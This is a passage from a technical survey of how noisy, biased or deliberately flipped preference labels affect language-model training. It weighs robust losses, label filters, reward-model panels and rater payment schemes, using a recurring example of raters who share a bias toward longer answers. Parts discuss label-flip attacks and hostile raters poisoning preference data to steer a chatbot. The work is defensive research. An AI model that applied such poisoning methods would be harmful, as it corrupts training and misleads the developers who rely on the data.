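Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the same preferences it would learn from clean labels, provided that the flip rates are correct. Their proof that the flip rates converge, described earlier, assumes that the language model is already accurate. Neither result covers the case where the flip rates and the model both start out wrong in the same direction.

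FA-DPO performed impressively in tests on the kind of error it models. Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialized formula to give each pair a simulated flip probability, and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 80%. With 40% of labels reversed in the HH_Golden dataset, FA-DPO predicted the clean labels 98.8% of the time, against 58.6% for DPO and 56.8% for rDPO. On the UltraFeedback dataset, rDPO fell to 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing and below DPO's 51.9%. Assuming a single flip rate can therefore reduce accuracy when the flips depend on content.

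However, flipped labels are easy to detect in HH_Golden. With no labels flipped, every method Xu and colleagues tried scored at least 96.8%, because the chosen and rejected answers came from noticeably different sources. A flipped label in such a dataset contradicts a very clear pattern, whereas a label that follows a shared bias is part of the pattern.

Luo and colleagues do without a model of the flips. Their method, RW-DPO, attaches a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 to each comparison:

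P(recorded label) = w × P(true preference agrees) + (1 − w) × P(true preference disagrees)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of ½ removes the comparison's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the comparison. If every label's weight could vary freely, almost any preferences would fit the labels, so the method penalizes weights that depart from 1. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit. The method then lowers the weights of labels that this fit contradicts by more than a set margin, trains again, and repeats. Labels consistent with the fit keep their full weight.

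For the coin pair, the first fit prefers B, so under that last rule only the 35% of labels that favor A can lose weight. With a 65% majority, the disagreement may be too mild for the method to reduce their weight. If the bias were strong enough to give B 95% of the votes, the few raters who got the arithmetic right would look unreliable.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any method of this kind. Suppose someone knows the true score difference d on a pair, sees one label, and has to decide whether it was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The chance of deciding wrongly is at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where e is about 2.718. This minimum is 27% on the coin pair, and it rises as the answers get closer, because a flip becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary hesitation. In their theorem, finding every flip in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons requires true differences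 of about 10 points on every pair. With a difference that large, the better answer would win more than 99.99% of the time.

### The direction of the first fit

RW-DPO has a guarantee for datasets in which a fixed share of the labels is flipped, even if the flips depend on content. One condition of the guarantee is that the first fit already points in the right direction.

Luo and colleagues prove this for a setting where each pair has numerical features, such as the differences in correctness and length, and the score difference is a weighted sum of those features. The proportions between the weights determine the direction of the preference, and their overall size determines how decisive it is. Doubling all the weights leaves the direction unchanged, but giving length more weight relative to correctness changes it. The angle between the true and fitted weights measures how much their directions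 differ.

When flips are random and the features are spread symmetrically, ordinary DPO is expected to get the direction right and only underestimate the size. Flips that depend on the features can change the direction, even if they are a minority. Luo and colleagues give an example with a true rule for ranking answers and a rival rule that agrees with it on most pairs. If the labels are reversed on exactly the pairs where the rules disagree, the clear labels in the dataset all fit the rival. DPO moves toward the rival, and RW-DPO, which starts from there, stays near it. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, a rival 36 degrees from the true rule disagrees with it on only a fifth of the pairs.

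A shared bias has the same effect. If raters respond to true quality plus some multiple of length, their labels still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a direction that leans toward length, so the labels show no sign of the bias. As a rough illustration, suppose that the coefficient of 0.249 that LMSYS estimated for a typical difference in length is all bias, that differences in true quality typically amount to 1 point, and that quality and length are unrelated and bell-shaped. The direction then turns by 14 degrees, and the majority of raters is wrong on about 8% of the pairs.

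Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction. They concentrated the flips on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference, and used skewed features so that these flips would distort the fit. They averaged the results over flip rates from 10 to 40% and twelve settings that varied the number of comparisons, the number of features and the typical gap between answers, with 100 repetitions each. The average error in direction was about 34 degrees for both ordinary DPO (0.591 radians) and rDPO (0.592). RW-DPO had the lowest error of the robust methods, at 32 degrees (0.566). Training on the true labels gave an error of 9 degrees (0.153).

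The best robust loss therefore removed only about 6% of the direction error that the flips had added. The average hides a difference between low and high flip rates:

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 15.9° | 13.9° | 8.8° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 24.5° | 21.5° | 8.8° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 37.1° | 35.8° | 8.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.2° | 58.6° | 8.8° |

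At 10%, RW-DPO removed more than a quarter of the added error, but by 40% it was no better than DPO. Luo and colleagues chose every method's settings using a separate set of clean labels, which helped all the robust methods but wouldn't be available to a developer with only ratings.

The total error, which counts size as well as direction, fell from 0.666 with DPO to 0.556 with rDPO and 0.526 with RW-DPO. Almost all of rDPO's improvement must have come from making the preference stronger, since its direction was no better. rDPO stretched the preference away from an even split in the same way on the coin pair. This helps if random flips have pulled the model's preferences too close to an even split, but does harm otherwise. In a version of the simulation with no flips, rDPO had an error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

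The simulation may understate the difficulty with a shared bias. It made labels more likely to be reversed when the irrelevant feature had a high value, regardless of which answer the label favored. When features are symmetric, such reversals balance out, and Luo and colleagues found that they did not distort the direction. A preference for length pushes labels toward longer answers, so it changes the direction whether or not the features are symmetric.

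### When content-dependent errors do little harm

Errors can depend on content without misleading a model about which answer is better. The theorem by Menon and colleagues described earlier shows that ordinary training finds the right winner on each pair, without any correction for flips, if the flip rate is below one half on every pair and is the same whichever answer is truly better. This also requires plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit the noisy labels as well as possible everywhere.

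The condition easiest to overlook is that the model must be flexible. A model limited to a few features can't treat each region of the data separately, so flips among long answers may change the weights it uses for short ones. Menon and colleagues note that their result may fail for such models. A large neural network can represent almost any pattern. But most answers appear in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues pointed out, so even a large network has to learn about each pair from similar pairs.

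The theorem also guarantees only the choice of winner. Suppose a developer wants to keep pairs on which at least 70% of raters would agree if nobody's label were flipped. According to a formula by Menon and colleagues, the matching cutoff for the recorded votes is 70% on a pair with no flips and 54% on a pair with a 40% flip rate. The developer can't apply the right cutoff without knowing each pair's flip rate. Reward models have a similar problem because reinforcement learning uses the size of a score difference as well as its sign. If two pairs had the same true difference of 1 point, the learned difference would be 1 for a pair with no flips and about 0.2 for a pair with a 40% flip rate.

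Many pairs in a biased dataset do meet the main requirement, because the right answer still gets most of the votes when the bias is smaller than its true advantage. rDPO can help on these pairs. With a bias of 0.5 against it, A gets 62% of the votes, and rDPO with e at 10% raises that to 65%, closer to the true 73%. But if the same bias favors A, its share is already too high at 82%, and rDPO raises it to 90%. A single correction can't fix both kinds of pair, and it increases the error on pairs where the bias has changed the winner.

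Robust losses do best with careless mistakes on easy pairs. Luo and colleagues tested this by reversing labels only where the true difference was at least 3.5 points, so that the better answer would normally win at least 97% of the time. RW-DPO marked 95% of the reversed labels as suspect and only 0.8% of the sound ones. Its direction error was 0.092, close to the 0.078 from true labels and well below DPO's 0.150. These methods can detect a reversed label on such a pair because it contradicts what the model has learned from thousands of other labels.

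### Tests that come closer to a shared bias

"Systematic" has several meanings, so published claims about systematic errors need a careful reading. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) test their method on two kinds of noise, which they say capture "systematic annotation errors" and the ambiguity of close pairs. One flips labels independently at a single rate. The other draws each label from a Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying the score difference by α. If α is 0.5, A's share on the coin pair falls from 73% to 62%, and as α approaches zero, the labels become pure guesses. This second kind of error could fairly be called systematic, because it follows a rule, depends on the pair and always makes raters less decisive than they should be. But the better answer always keeps its majority, and no feature such as length gains an advantage.

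PORT adjusts the influence of individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up an answer. This is reasonable because a rejected answer can contain correct steps and a chosen one can contain a mistake. However, the weights can't be negative. If raters chose B, training can reduce the influence of some of its tokens, but it can't reverse the preference for them.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) comes closer to addressing systematic error, since it lists length and confident wording among the causes of bad labels. The method treats each label as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied, and reinforces, reverses or flattens the preference accordingly. The mixture depends on how strongly the model being trained agrees with the label. A model that has learned to favor longer responses will agree with labels that favor them, so the method will tend to treat those labels as clean.

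PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. It isn't clear that it did better by finding wrong labels. When Luo and colleagues flipped 10, 20 and 30% of the labels at random, 10, 20 and 30% of PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs, about what random correction would give. It still beat a model trained by DPO on clean labels about 54% of the time. RW-DPO put 26 to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs but had almost the same win rate. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so perhaps they mainly keep the model from fitting labels in general too strongly. A reward model judged the comparisons, so if it shared a bias toward longer answers with the raters, learning that bias would not have lowered a method's win rate.

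The most relevant test flips labels in a way that creates a bias toward short answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes a method called GAPO. For each batch of training pairs, GAPO temporarily changes the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its average preference for the chosen answers. It then gives less weight to pairs where the preference drops sharply, on the theory that wrong labels tend to produce fragile preferences. All the weights stay positive, so the method never reverses a label.

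Cho, Kim and Kim selected pairs in Anthropic's HH data by answer length, reversed their labels, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the data. They then measured how often the model agreed with test labels. Dr. DPO, another robust method, weights whole pairs.

| Labels flipped by length | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
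| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

At 10%, GAPO's advantage over DPO is large, which is evidence that a robust loss can resist errors that follow length. But GAPO was already 3.5 points ahead with no labels flipped, so the flips account for only part of the advantage. Flips that follow length are also more damaging than random ones. GAPO still reached 59.8% with 40% of labels flipped at random.

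How far this applies to a shared bias depends on whether the rest of the data contradicted the injected errors. At low flip rates, it almost certainly did. Wu's reward models, trained on the original HH labels, gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers. The injected errors favored shorter ones, so they conflicted with both the quality of the answers and the dataset's existing tilt toward length. When raters share an ordinary preference for longer answers, they apply it to every pair, so there is no unaffected majority of labels to contradict it.

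The decline at higher rates fits this explanation. Suppose that the longer answer had won half of the original comparisons and that all the flips came from that half. At flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the share of wrong labels in that half would be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so most of its labels would be wrong at the two highest rates. GAPO's lead over DPO at these four rates shrinks from 11.6 points to 4.0, 2.3 and zero. At 40%, both methods score 52%, roughly what a model would score by always picking the shorter answer if the longer one were right in about half of the test pairs.

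The test labels came from the same dataset without the injected flips, so they still contain any preference the original raters had for longer responses. A method that resisted the injected bias by keeping the original one would get full credit. To test a robust loss against a shared bias, a developer would have to train on the raters' unaltered labels and score the result against an answer key.

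## Filtering out suspect labels and suspect raters

A developer can also remove suspect data instead of changing how it counts. A filter needs some sign that a label is bad. The label may fit poorly with the rest of the data, sit where an error would do unusual damage, or come from a rater who often disagrees with others. These signs are useful against careless and hostile labels because such labels are usually in the minority. They are less useful when raters share a bias, because the wrong label is then often the common one.

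### Labels that fit the model badly

The simplest filter trains a model on all the labels, discards those with the highest penalties and trains again. This relies on the model having learned the right answer from other labels, so that a wrong label gets a high penalty. Suppose the better answer on an easy pair would normally win 95% of the votes, and 10% of the labels then flip at random. A model fitted to these votes gives the better answer an 86% chance of winning a vote. The penalty is 0.15 for a vote in its favor and 1.97 for a vote against it. Discarding the votes against it would remove 14% of the labels, of which about two thirds are flips and the rest are honest minority votes.

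On the coin pair, a model that fits the votes gives B, the wrong answer, a probability of 65%. The penalty is 0.43 for the wrong label and 1.05 for the correct one, so the filter removes correct labels first. If it discards 10 of every 100 labels on this pair, B's share rises to 72%. If it discards 35, all the remaining labels favor B.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a gentler version called R3M. They add a correction, δ, to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label:

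P(recorded label) = σ(d + δ)

Here d is the score difference in favor of the recorded answer. A positive δ accounts for a label that the scores contradict. Since large enough corrections could account for any label, training adds a penalty of λ times the size of each δ. If the scores give a label a probability below 1 − λ, the best δ raises it to exactly 1 − λ. Otherwise, the best δ is zero. This limits how strongly any single label can influence the scores, with λ setting the limit.

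With λ at 0.5, R3M corrects the votes for A on the coin pair but not the votes for B, so the votes for A have less influence on the model than they would in ordinary training. If the model can fit this pair separately, the influence of the two sets of votes balances when B's probability reaches 73%. R3M would then put B ahead by 1 point, when A is really ahead by 1 point.

R3M did better on the errors it was meant for. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on artificial preference labels and scored them on a scale where training on the true reward counts as 1. After they reversed the clearest 12.5% of preferences, one robot scored 0.82 with R3M and 0.75 with ordinary training. With 25% reversed, both methods did poorly, scoring 0.26 and 0.21. They also trained language models on two human datasets without adding errors. R3M adjusted 1.2% of the labels in the dialogue dataset and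 10.8% in the summarization dataset. Models trained with R3M beat a reference model 64% of the time on dialogue and 62% on summaries, compared with 60% and 58% for DPO. A plain filter that discarded poorly fitting pairs and retrained got 55% on dialogue, worse than DPO, and 63% on summaries. An AI judge picked the winners, and it may share the raters' biases.

One of the robot experiments tested something closer to a shared bias. The simulated raters gave too much weight to the latest part of each movement, and R3M still helped, raising one score from 0.69 to 0.79. Methods like this can therefore reduce the harm from some systematic errors. Perhaps these raters judged enough pairs correctly that many of their mistakes contradicted the rest of the data. Bukharin and colleagues also chose each method's settings by how well the robots actually performed, which a developer with only ratings can't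 do.

The theoretical guarantee for R3M covers a simplified setting in which each answer has its own score. Suppose there are n comparisons, and s of them depart from the true Bradley–Terry formula. The average squared error in the learned score differences is at most

(4 / γ²) × (4s/n + C × m/n)

where m is the number of scores to learn, C is a constant and γ is at most ¼. As the dataset grows, this limit shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. For example, s could be the square root of n, which means 100 outliers among 10,000 comparisons but only 1,000 among a million.

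A length bias affects every pair whose answers differ in length, including pairs where it doesn't change the winner. Collecting more data adds such pairs at the same rate, so the condition fails. The formula still gives a limit, but one too loose to be useful. If only a fifth of the comparisons were outliers, the limit would stay above 51 however much data the developer collected, which allows a typical error of about 7 points in a score difference.

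The proof uses a penalty equivalent to setting λ to 1. At that setting, a label would get a correction only if its probability were below zero, so every δ is zero and R3M reduces to ordinary training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that R3M is better than ordinary training, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Limiting the damage from a corrupted share

Another approach is for the developer to assume that at most a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, and to look for a training method whose result can't be too bad no matter which entries are corrupt. Statisticians call this assumption the Huber contamination model.

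Mandal and colleagues use trimming against the attacker described earlier. Their method first removes comparisons with extreme features, because the attacker can change the answers as well as the labels. It then starts from a neutral reward model, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of labels that fit best, refits the model to those, and repeats until the fit barely improves. Finally, it applies a form of reinforcement learning that tolerates corrupt data.

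How much worse the trained model can be than the best one depends on ε and on how varied the comparisons are. The last column uses an ε of 7.6%, the share of labels that would change if a fifth of the pairs were like the coin pair.

| What the comparisons must cover | The loss grows with | ε = 1% | ε = 7.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, thoroughly | Slightly more than ε | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The average features of a good model's answers | √ε | 0.10 | 0.28 |
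| The ways a good model's answers differ from those in the data | The fourth root of ε | 0.32 | 0.53 |

These figures are multiplied by constants that can be large. For a one-step task with ten features and all other constants set to 1, the √ε guarantee permits a loss of 8.7 points when ε is 7.6%. No two answers in this setting can differ by more than 6.3 points, so the guarantee rules out nothing. It is tighter against a small attack, permitting a loss of 1 point when ε is 0.1%. Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, so their work doesn't show how well the method protects a language model.

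The guarantee is also little help in predicting how trimming will affect a particular dataset. On the coin pair, trimming removes votes for A, as any filter based on fit would. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, giving less weight to poorly fitting labels barely corrected the direction of the learned preference.

A filter can avoid this fault by ignoring the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which measures how far apart the two answers in each pair are in the features that the model uses. It removes the K pairs with the largest differences, because a reversed label on one of those would distort training the most. The difference is the same whichever answer won, so Trim-K removes these pairs whether their labels are right or wrong.

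One test of Trim-K reversed 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons. When the reversed labels were on the pairs with the largest differences, Trim-K reduced the gap between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018, on a standard measure of how much two models' probabilities differ. Against a more sophisticated attack aimed at a particular outcome, trimming reduced the gap only from 0.130 to 0.118, with both versions also using a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Trim-K removes random flips no better than chance, because they are as common among the removed pairs as among the rest. Its guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of reversed labels, but setting K too high throws away good data.

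Trim-K doesn't single out correct labels for removal, but it leaves a shared bias in place. Choosing pairs without looking at their labels gives a smaller sample of the same rater behavior, so a model fitted to it will generally learn the same weight for length. This doesn't hold if the two answers in every sampled pair are the same length, because the labels then can't be used to estimate how raters respond to length.

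*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) instead looks for corruption by checking whether many comparisons are consistent with one another. Suppose raters have compared every pair among a set of answers to one prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score differences add up, so if B is 0.62 points ahead of A, and A is 0.5 ahead of C, then B must be 1.12 ahead of C. When an attacker changes a few results, the differences no longer add up. CURATRON puts all the differences in a table and splits it into the sum of two tables, one in which the differences add up and one that is zero almost everywhere. It treats the second as the corruption.

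In simulations with 500 answers, where each corrupt result was off by 5 to 10 points, this recovered the true ranking better than three standard methods. The proof, however, limits the number of corrupt comparisons per answer to the number of answers divided by at least 1,024. A prompt would therefore need more than a thousand answers before each could have even one corrupt comparison, and preference datasets seldom have nearly that many per prompt.

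The shared bias adds 1.62 points to B's score in every comparison that includes B, so the score differences still add up. Nguyen and colleagues treat a table with this structure as a sign of clean data. But raters who all overvalue length to the same degree would produce a table that passes this test and still gives the wrong ranking.

### Raters who disagree with the crowd

A developer can score each rater by how often they agree with the majority and dismiss those who score too low, instead of examining labels one by one. This method assumes that the majority is usually right and that careless or hostile raters disagree with it more often than good ones do.

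Suppose several people rate the same 100 pairs, and the majority is right on 70 but wrong on the other 30 because of a shared bias. For simplicity, assume the raters never hesitate.

| Rater | Agreements where the majority is right | Agreements where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| Shares the majority's bias | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| Clicks at random | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% on average |
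| Always picks the worse answer | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30% |

A cutoff of 80% correctly removes the careless rater and the hostile one, but it also removes the only rater who is always right and keeps the one who is wrong 30 times. If a fifth of the raters were always right and the rest shared the bias, a fifth of the votes on the 30 difficult pairs would be correct, and the cutoff would remove all of those correct votes.

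Lowering the cutoff to 60% would keep the accurate rater and still remove nearly everyone who clicks at random, since such a rater reaches 60% on 100 pairs only about 3% of the time. But it wouldn't reduce the bias, because the biased raters would still have perfect scores. A biased rater who got better at the 30 difficult pairs would also lose one point of agreement for each extra pair they got right.

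A careful attacker can also pass the filter. A rater who follows the majority except on one topic, which makes up 5% of the pairs, scores 95%.

Scoring raters by their own consistency avoids using the crowd as the standard but misses a steady bias toward longer answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, some verdicts changed, but the new ones may not have been more accurate. OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT by comparing them with its own researchers, which helps only to the extent that the researchers don't share the raters' bias. Questions with known answers are a better standard, whether the developer uses them to dismiss raters or to set their pay.

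### Panels of reward models

Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so a rater's label can't be compared with other raters' labels for the same pair. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used a panel of eight reward models instead. They chose models with high scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and counted how many agreed with each label in Anthropic's HH dataset. No model agreed with the label in 7% of cases, and only one to three agreed in another 19%.

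Three people then reviewed 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how much the panel agreed with the original label. They could also say that both answers were good or both were bad. In the group with no agreement, the reviewers attributed 64% of the labels they also opposed to plain mistakes. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater chose a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. The panel is evidently good at finding careless labels like this.

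Yeh and colleagues used these findings to design a cleaning method that reverses every label all eight models oppose. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, it also removes labels that only one to three models support, because both answers in those pairs are often bad. It keeps all other labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. Its answers also received a higher average score from a ninth reward model, 7.32 compared with 5.30. Reversing all the labels with little or no support raised that average slightly further, to 7.40, which suggests that the score partly reflects how closely the data match what reward models prefer.

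If all eight models shared the bias on the coin pair, they would agree with each of the 65 votes for B and disagree with each of the 35 votes for A. The method would keep the wrong labels and reverse the correct ones, so B's share would rise from 65% to 100%.

The models' training data make a shared bias plausible. According to their listed sources, five of the eight models were trained partly on the HH dataset, whose labels they were supposed to check, and six on UltraFeedback, a set of ratings by AI models. One was also trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which tend to favor longer answers. Yeh and colleagues argue that a panel reduces the biases of individual models, but this is true only of biases that the models don't share.

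The panel may judge some pairs better than the original raters did, partly because one member's training included an adjustment for length. Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the data with eight models trained only on HH, and the resulting language models scored no higher than 5.80, so the outside models did contribute something. But the panel's judgment is uneven. On RewardBench, its members scored between 97 and 99 out of 100 on ordinary chat comparisons and between 51 and 77 on difficult ones. If all eight oppose a label on a difficult pair, someone should check it again before reversing it.

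Studies of other AI judges suggest that unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language-model judges shared so many mistakes that they provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training shared more errors than different models did on average, but using different model families didn't remove the problem. If the eight reward models were as closely correlated as those ten judges, they would be worth about 3.3 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure of about 2.2 for nine judges, and argues that no way of weighting the votes can recover the missing information.

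A developer can't estimate the common error from how much the judges disagree. *Wrong Together* (2026) shows why, using AI models that imitate human users. It splits each model's error into a part common to all the models and a part specific to that model. Changing the common part moves the models' average but leaves the differences between them unchanged. In the paper's data, 58% of the variation in error was common to all the models. Nobody has published such a figure for the eight reward models, and calculating one would require pairs for which the right answer is known.

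### Filters with an outside reference

These objections apply to filters that check labels against the ratings themselves or against models with the same leanings. A filter that checks labels against another source can catch systematic errors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested one such filter. An influence function estimates how a model's penalty on a small reference set would change if a particular training label counted slightly more. A label is suspect if giving it more weight would raise the penalty, no matter how many other labels agree with it.

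Suppose the reference set contains other probability questions in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. Giving more weight to the votes for B on the coin pair would make the reward model do worse on those questions, while giving more weight to the votes for A would help. The filter would now suspect the votes for B, even though they are the majority.

Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the HH dataset and reversed 6.6% of the labels so that the longer answer won. Their reference set contained only pairs in which the original rater had chosen the shorter answer. Influence functions ranked a reversed label as more suspect than an unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels reversed to favor flattering or overly agreeable answers, the figure was 71%. Filters based on the model's confidence, or on how unusual a pair looked, scored about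 60%. Influence functions needed as few as 50 reference pairs.

The results depended heavily on the reference set. They were worse when Min and colleagues used all the held-out pairs, or only those in which the longer answer had won. A reference set from a different dataset reduced the figure for length from 80% to 62%. A developer therefore has to know which bias to look for and find suitable examples that go against it.

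The filter also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers checked the 100 most suspect labels in the original HH data and judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. They judged 13 of 100 random labels to be wrong. Deleting all the suspect labels would discard almost as many correct ones as wrong ones. That isn't surprising, since a reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would do perfectly on a reference set in which the shorter answer always wins. It would be safer to send the suspect labels to an expert, or to use a reference set that also contains long answers known to be correct.

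In these experiments, most of the labels were sound. Min and colleagues also simulated a rater, Bob, who labeled the whole training set with the wrong priorities. His judgments combined scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and he gave verbosity a large positive weight. An expert, Alice, gave it a negative weight but labeled only 432 pairs. Bob's labels initially matched Alice's priorities about 73% of the time. Using influence functions to adjust his weights raised the match rate by 15.8%, while two methods for detecting unusual pairs lowered it.

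The simulation assumes that Bob and Alice agree on how correct each answer is and differ only in how much they care about correctness. But a rater who believes that heads is due would give B a high score for correctness, so caring more about correctness would only strengthen that rater's preference for B.

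## Paying raters to report truthfully

Filters act on labels that raters have already given. A developer can also try to influence the labels beforehand, with payments designed so that each rater earns the most by reporting what they believe. Such payments would deter someone who votes for long answers to earn money or steer the chatbot. But they would not correct a rater who thinks heads is due after five tails, because that rater already reports what they believe.

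### What a strategyproof method guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues express the goal as an inequality. Let Jᵢ be the average score that rater i's own reward function gives to the trained model's answers. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater i and whatever labels the others give,

expected Jᵢ with truthful labels from i ≥ expected Jᵢ with labels based on any invented scores

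The condition does not include the correct answer, so it can hold on the coin pair even though 65% of the truthful labels favor B.

Strategyproofness can make the trained model worse for raters even when they make no mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure success by how much raters like the model on average. They prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof treats training as an election. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can ignore what most people want.

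They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof and needs further assumptions. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, then uses the median weight. Suppose five raters weight length at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If the last rater pretends that their weight is 10, the average rises from 1.1 to 2.84, but the median stays at 1.1. If length deserves no weight, the median is off by 1.1 whether or not the last rater lies. With more raters and labels, the method approaches the model that raters like best on average, which still contains their bias.

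### Payment based on other raters' comparisons

Hired raters may care more about their pay than about the trained model. Peer prediction pays them according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons. It takes three answers to the same prompt, X, Y and Z, and three raters. Rater i compares X with Y, rater j compares Z with Y, and rater k compares Z with X. Each report s is +1 if the rater prefers the answer named first and −1 otherwise. Then

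payment to i = sᵢ × sⱼ − sᵢ × sₖ

Rater i is paid 2 for agreeing only with j, −2 for agreeing only with k, and 0 otherwise. If i finds X better than Y, that is evidence that X is good and Y is poor. Rater i should then expect that j, who compares Z with Y, will probably prefer Z and report +1, and that k, who compares Z with X, will probably prefer X and report −1. Rater i therefore gets the highest expected payment by honestly reporting +1.

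Chen, Feng and Yu prove this under two main assumptions. The first is that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X beats Z even more often, as it does under the Bradley–Terry formula. The second is that raters have no reason to expect one answer to win before they look at the answers. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Among equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy, none pays more than honest reporting, and only the one in which everyone reverses their reports pays as much.

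Here, reporting honestly means reporting the comparison that the rater perceives. In the filtering example, raters perceive answer C as 0.5 points worse than A and 1.12 worse than B. Suppose rater i compares B with A, j compares C with A, and k compares C with B. On average, j's report is −0.245 and k's is −0.508. Reporting B therefore earns i the difference, 0.263, on average, and reporting A loses the same amount.

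Chen, Feng and Yu also show that the best-paid report is the one most likely to avoid a cycle, such as B over A, A over C and C over B. A shared preference for length creates no cycles. They tested the scheme on people's sushi rankings and on music-listening data from Last.fm. Honesty still paid better than misreporting, even though the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly. For questions of taste like these, a developer wants to know what people perceive as better.

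The assumption about advance expectations is harder to meet with AI answers. A rater who knows that long answers usually win has reason to expect B, the longer answer, to win even before reading it. That rater might work out that A is correct and still expect to earn more by reporting B.

This temptation is stronger under output agreement, a simpler scheme that pays a rater for matching another rater chosen at random. On the coin pair, B matches 65% of the time and A 35%, so at 10 cents a match, reporting B earns 6.5 cents on average and reporting A earns 3.5. Raters don't know these percentages and have to estimate them. Suppose those who prefer B expect 80% of raters to choose it, and those who prefer A expect 70% to choose B. Both groups then expect to earn more by reporting B. The payment could lead the 35% who prefer A, the correct answer, to report B instead, making the wrong answer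 unanimous.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that output agreement encourages raters to overreport the majority answer. It is truthful only if raters who see an answer as better think others most likely do too.

Even a slight imbalance between two reports can grow until every rater gives the same one. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who form a detailed impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose the cutoff for "high" is slightly above the average essay. A grader whose impression is just above the cutoff thinks a second grader has only a 48% chance of being above it too, so she does better by reporting "low". Once such graders switch, the effective cutoff rises and the next group has the same reason to switch, until everyone reports "low".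 On the coin pair, raters who only slightly prefer A would presumably be the first to switch.

Paying raters for agreement also affects those with no opinion, who are common in the data Ghafouri and colleagues examined. These raters have no belief to report, but the payment gives them a reason to guess which answer others will like, and the longer answer is an easy guess.

### When a shortcut pays better than careful work

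Later schemes compare reports across tasks to discourage blind agreement. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) reward two raters for agreeing on the same task and deduct money when their reports on different tasks match. A rater who always picks the answer on the left therefore earns nothing on average. They prove that no strategy pays more than honesty, and that any strategy that ignores the task pays less.

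In the proof, each rater has one piece of information per task. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that real raters have more. A student grading a classmate's essay can read it carefully or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. In their model, careful reading takes effort but gives a useful signal. The signal from a glance takes no effort, is the same for every rater and may be unrelated to quality.

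Their result covers schemes that calculate pay only from raters' reports, work for any group of three or more, and don't require the developer to know in advance how the useful signals are distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which careful honesty is not the equilibrium that pays every rater the most. If careful reading takes effort, there are also situations in which every rater would be better off if they all used the low-effort signal.

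To prove this, suppose judgments based on length alone have the same statistical pattern as careful judgments would. A scheme that depends only on the reports must pay the same for both, but judging by length takes less effort.

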